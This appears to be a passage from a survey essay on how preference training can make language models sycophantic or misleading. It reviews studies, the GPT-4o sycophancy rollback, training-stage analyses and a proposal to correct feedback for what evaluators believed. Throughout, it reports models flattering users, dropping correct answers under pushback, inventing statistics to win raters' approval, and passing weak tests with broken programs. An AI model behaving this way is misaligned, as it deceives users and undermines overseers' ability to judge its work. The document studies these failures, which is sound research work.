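Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The weak-to-strong experiments on reward modelling, with their low PGR, stopped at this step. In full preference training, reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty with weight β keeps the assistant close to its starting behaviour. With the best possible trade-off, the final probability of a reply y is proportional to

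π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability before this training.

Training a model to maximize a reward learned from raters' choices can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose raters choose the reply that agrees with the user 56% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. A model that only predicted their choices would output 56%. The corresponding gap in reward is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Let β be the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model. If the assistant originally agreed with users in 30% of its replies, it would agree in 35% after training with β at 1, and in 83% with β at 0.1.

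Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse this effect in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). To a first approximation, agreement increases if the starting model's agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than its other replies. Such differences in reward were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase.

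Reinforcement learning also lets a model find errors that no labelled example contained, because the model tries out replies that no rater has seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early case from 2017, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the ball.

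Some newer methods involve less of this search. For instance, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Repeating, agreeing and persuading

Training on human judgements could make a model less truthful in several ways. Suppose many raters wrongly believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. A model that copies their mistake makes this claim to every user. A sycophantic model makes it only to users who already seem to believe it, and tells sceptical users the opposite. A persuasive model invents a clinical trial to support the claim, so that even a rater who had doubts approves the answer.

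Sycophancy, persuasion and the copying of raters' mistakes each require a different test. Researchers can detect sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes. To detect persuasion, they can check whether people approve more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. To show that a model copies its raters' mistakes, they need to compare how often it repeats those mistakes with how often a model trained on correct labels makes them.

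### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. All five assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user said they liked it or had written it. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even tentatively, reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

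The researchers then looked for a cause in the training data. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published preference data and had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. Any single feature changed the probability of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

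The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment, so a truthful reply had to disagree with the user. They compared a reply that convincingly endorsed the misconception with a brief correction and with a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the endorsement above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually rated the explanatory correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

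The 95% figure arises partly because a developed argument was compared with a bare statement. The endorsements were also unusually persuasive, because another reward model had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. They therefore don't represent what assistants normally write, but they are a reasonable approximation of what heavy optimisation might produce.

Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair, making the same choice between endorsements and full corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the test measures how well people detect a convincing falsehood, not how much they enjoy agreement.

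The similar decline in people and the reward model doesn't prove that the model learned its errors from people. Sharma and colleagues defined a misconception's difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to its being true, so the hardest cases were ones that a closely related model judged wrongly or with low confidence. The reward model might have misjudged these cases even if its training labels had been perfect.

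Optimising for the reward had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies with the Claude 2 reward model made two forms of sycophancy less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. In another test, the researchers told a model to write sycophantic replies and chose the best of 4,096. Choosing with the reward model made the replies more truthful, but much less so than choosing with a perfect judge of truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of the perfect judge's.

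### Raters who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem.

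For the passages, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated evaluators who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

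New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each passage question, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators approved outputs from after training more often, although correctness barely changed.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
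|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than guessing. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, while their approval rate rose by only 6. If the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, the evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers than before, so persuasion towards approval cannot fully explain the result. The arguments seem to have become harder to judge for both correct and incorrect answers.

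Some trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They found that the story passages had been cut so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its reward only by being more convincing.

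Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, passages with the general reward. With a newer model and a more realistic setup, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model learned little that was useful. After they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to improve accuracy greatly. The original result for that setting is therefore unreliable, and the other passage result is doubtful if it used the same shortened text. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

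If the critics are right, the faulty passages accidentally created a case in which the model could not find the correct answer and could gain reward only by persuading its raters. Developers could face the same situation with questions that neither the model nor its raters can answer. The study would then show what may happen on such questions, but not that ordinary preference training on answerable questions makes models misleading.

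### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28 because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

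The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users were therefore rating replies that might flatter them, unlike the crowd workers who judged other people's misconceptions. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes such as fresher data and better use of users' stored information, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

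The company's usual tests did not catch the problem. Small user trials of the new model went well, but they relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so a bias in the ratings would also have made the trial results look better. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and the company released the update because of the positive user results.

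This is good evidence that changing the mix of rewards can quickly make a widely used assistant more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things together and published no experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI also credits another reward signal with limiting sycophancy, so the effect of preference training depends on whose judgements it uses and how it weights them.

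### Sycophancy in newer models

Developers have since reported large improvements. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website Wizwand, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on the company's own test, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of companies' claims.

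Results are less favourable when users push back repeatedly. SYCON-Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under such pressure over several turns. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists rates from April 2026 of 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for GPT-5.2, 34% for the older GPT-4o and 16% for Llama 4 Scout. If each rate comes from 100 cases, as the name suggests, the gap between the two GPT models is larger than chance would normally produce.

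These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of defining sycophancy in the research and no studies that checked whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Sycophancy persisted in models released in late 2025, but the available scores don't show a single trend. They also don't cover the models released later in 2026.

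### Which stage of training produces it

If sycophancy came only from preference training, it should be rare before that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published a version from each training stage. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Test | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
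|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer after the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The largest increase after SFT came from a different method, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, which raised one model's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

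The researchers also found a direction in each model's internal activity that tracks sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In every model, the four sources that activated it most were SFT datasets. But the preferred replies in the preference data also activated it more than the rejected ones, so the preference data still favoured sycophancy.

This shows that sycophancy can be well established before preference training, but human feedback may still have contributed. Much of the SFT data was written by leading models that had already undergone preference training, so an assistant could pick up sycophancy from feedback given to another model. All three assistants learned their preferences with DPO or a similar method, so the study provides little evidence about an assistant that searches for high-scoring replies.

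*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between following a claim in the prompt and giving up an answer when the user objects, two behaviours that other studies often combine.

For claims in the prompt, they measure how firmly the model holds its answer and how far the claim moves it. If p(own) and p(other) are the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one, the model's lead is

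gap = ln p(own) − ln p(other),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2. A model that gives its answer 60% and the alternative 20% has a gap of 1.1, so it switches. A model that gives them 90% and 2% has a gap of 3.8, so it keeps its answer, although the suggestion influenced both models equally.

Across five model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the pretrained models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable. The researchers chose ten such comparisons between kinds of claim and checked them on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same kind of claim got more weight before and after later training. Later training also made the models hold their answers more firmly, so they switched less often without necessarily giving the claims less weight.

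The tendency to give in when a user objects during a conversation had a different origin. When the user offered no reason or alternative, the three pretrained models the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers, but the released assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. The tendency was already present after SFT, and preference training with DPO weakened it in one model family and strengthened it in another.

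This seems to contradict the table's 68% for pretrained models. But the objections in that test proposed another answer and became more insistent over four rounds, and pretrained models often produce malformed conversations. Naming an alternative also had a much stronger effect on the models Yao and colleagues tested.

Pretraining therefore seems to teach models to treat what people say as evidence, which is often reasonable, while later training seems to teach them to give in to users. Pretraining on human text also doesn't easily explain why assistants validate users so much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

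### A simulated rater or a few simple biases

Something simpler than the SmartVault's human simulator can explain most of the behaviour in these studies. The 23 features predicted raters' choices about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which was correct about 72% of the time. A short list of general tendencies may therefore account for most of what that model learned about its raters.

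The comparison is limited because the two methods could reach similar accuracy by being right about different pairs, and disagreement among raters may prevent any method from doing much better. The features also came from GPT-4, which had to understand each conversation to judge whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs.

The way assistants give in to users also looks more like a simple rule than a simulation of the rater. When the user named another answer, the OLMo-2 assistants abandoned all the correct answers they held most firmly. These were probably answers to some of the easiest questions, where a knowledgeable rater would notice the mistake. A good simulator would have given in mainly where the rater was likely to be wrong.

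The programs that passed evaluators' tests are harder to classify. Training did not include those tests, so the model might have learned to predict them. But its reward came from passing simple tests, and the evaluators also wrote simple tests, so a program that worked only on simple inputs would pass both sets.

Simple rules need not come from a single mechanism. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but from layer 14 onwards the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly. Suppressing one kind might therefore leave the others in place. The finding doesn't show that the model represents its raters' beliefs.

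This evidence does not rule out that more capable models might simulate people more fully. The imitation saliency objection is about future models that predict people well. Also, a simple bias may be enough to earn a high reward until raters learn to recognise it.

### Students of fallible people

In theory, a model trained on human preferences can also be more accurate than the people who label its data. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A reward model that averages over thousands of raters could benefit in the same way, but averaging can't remove a misconception that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can also give raters the same bias, and that checking whether raters agree would not reveal it.

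Some of the results above fit the optimistic view. Non-expert crowd workers usually recognised the truth, even when the arguments against it were selected to be convincing, and a reward model trained partly on human judgements made a deliberately sycophantic model more truthful. Preference training also reduced several of the sycophancy scores in open models. But none of them shows a model becoming more accurate than the people who trained it.

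The most direct test would repeat the weak-to-strong experiments with non-expert humans as supervisors, on questions that have trustworthy answers. None of the human-feedback studies described here does this. They show that human judgements can reward falsehoods, but they don't provide a PGR or an error-copying rate for human supervisors.

### Correcting feedback for what the evaluator believed

Developers might be able to learn from a mistaken evaluator's feedback without copying the mistake. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believed had happened and treating the feedback as a judgement of that. If a person rewards a robot hand because it seems to hold a ball, the system should learn that the person values grasping the ball, not placing a hand in front of it.

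In their formal version, an outcome has features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and the evaluator attaches a value to each. Let λ be the list of features that are actually present, ε the list that the evaluator believes are present, and R the list of values. The true value of the outcome and the feedback it receives are

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ.

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 10 and nothing else matters. If the robot only puts its hand in front of the ball, it still gets feedback of 10, because the evaluator believes it grasped the ball. An ordinary learner would assign the 10 to putting the hand there, but a learner that knows ε can infer that grasping is worth 10 and that this outcome, where λ is zero, is worth nothing.

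Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. Suppose the evaluator also cares whether the ball is undamaged, but always assumes that a grasped ball is undamaged. Feedback of 10 then shows only that the two features are worth 10 together, so the value of a grasped but damaged ball remains unknown. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across their observations to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

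Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so the researchers also show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large language model. The language model's knowledge of what people tend to believe, which could make human mistakes easier to copy, would then help correct for those mistakes.

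The proposal is only theoretical so far. It resembles evaluation-conditioned training, in which the prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility, but it depends on knowing what the evaluator believed about each outcome. A wrong model of those beliefs could do harm, because training would then treat sound feedback as a mistake. In the SmartVault example, developers would need to know both that an observer believes the diamond is safe and whether it really is, but they wanted the AI to answer that second question.
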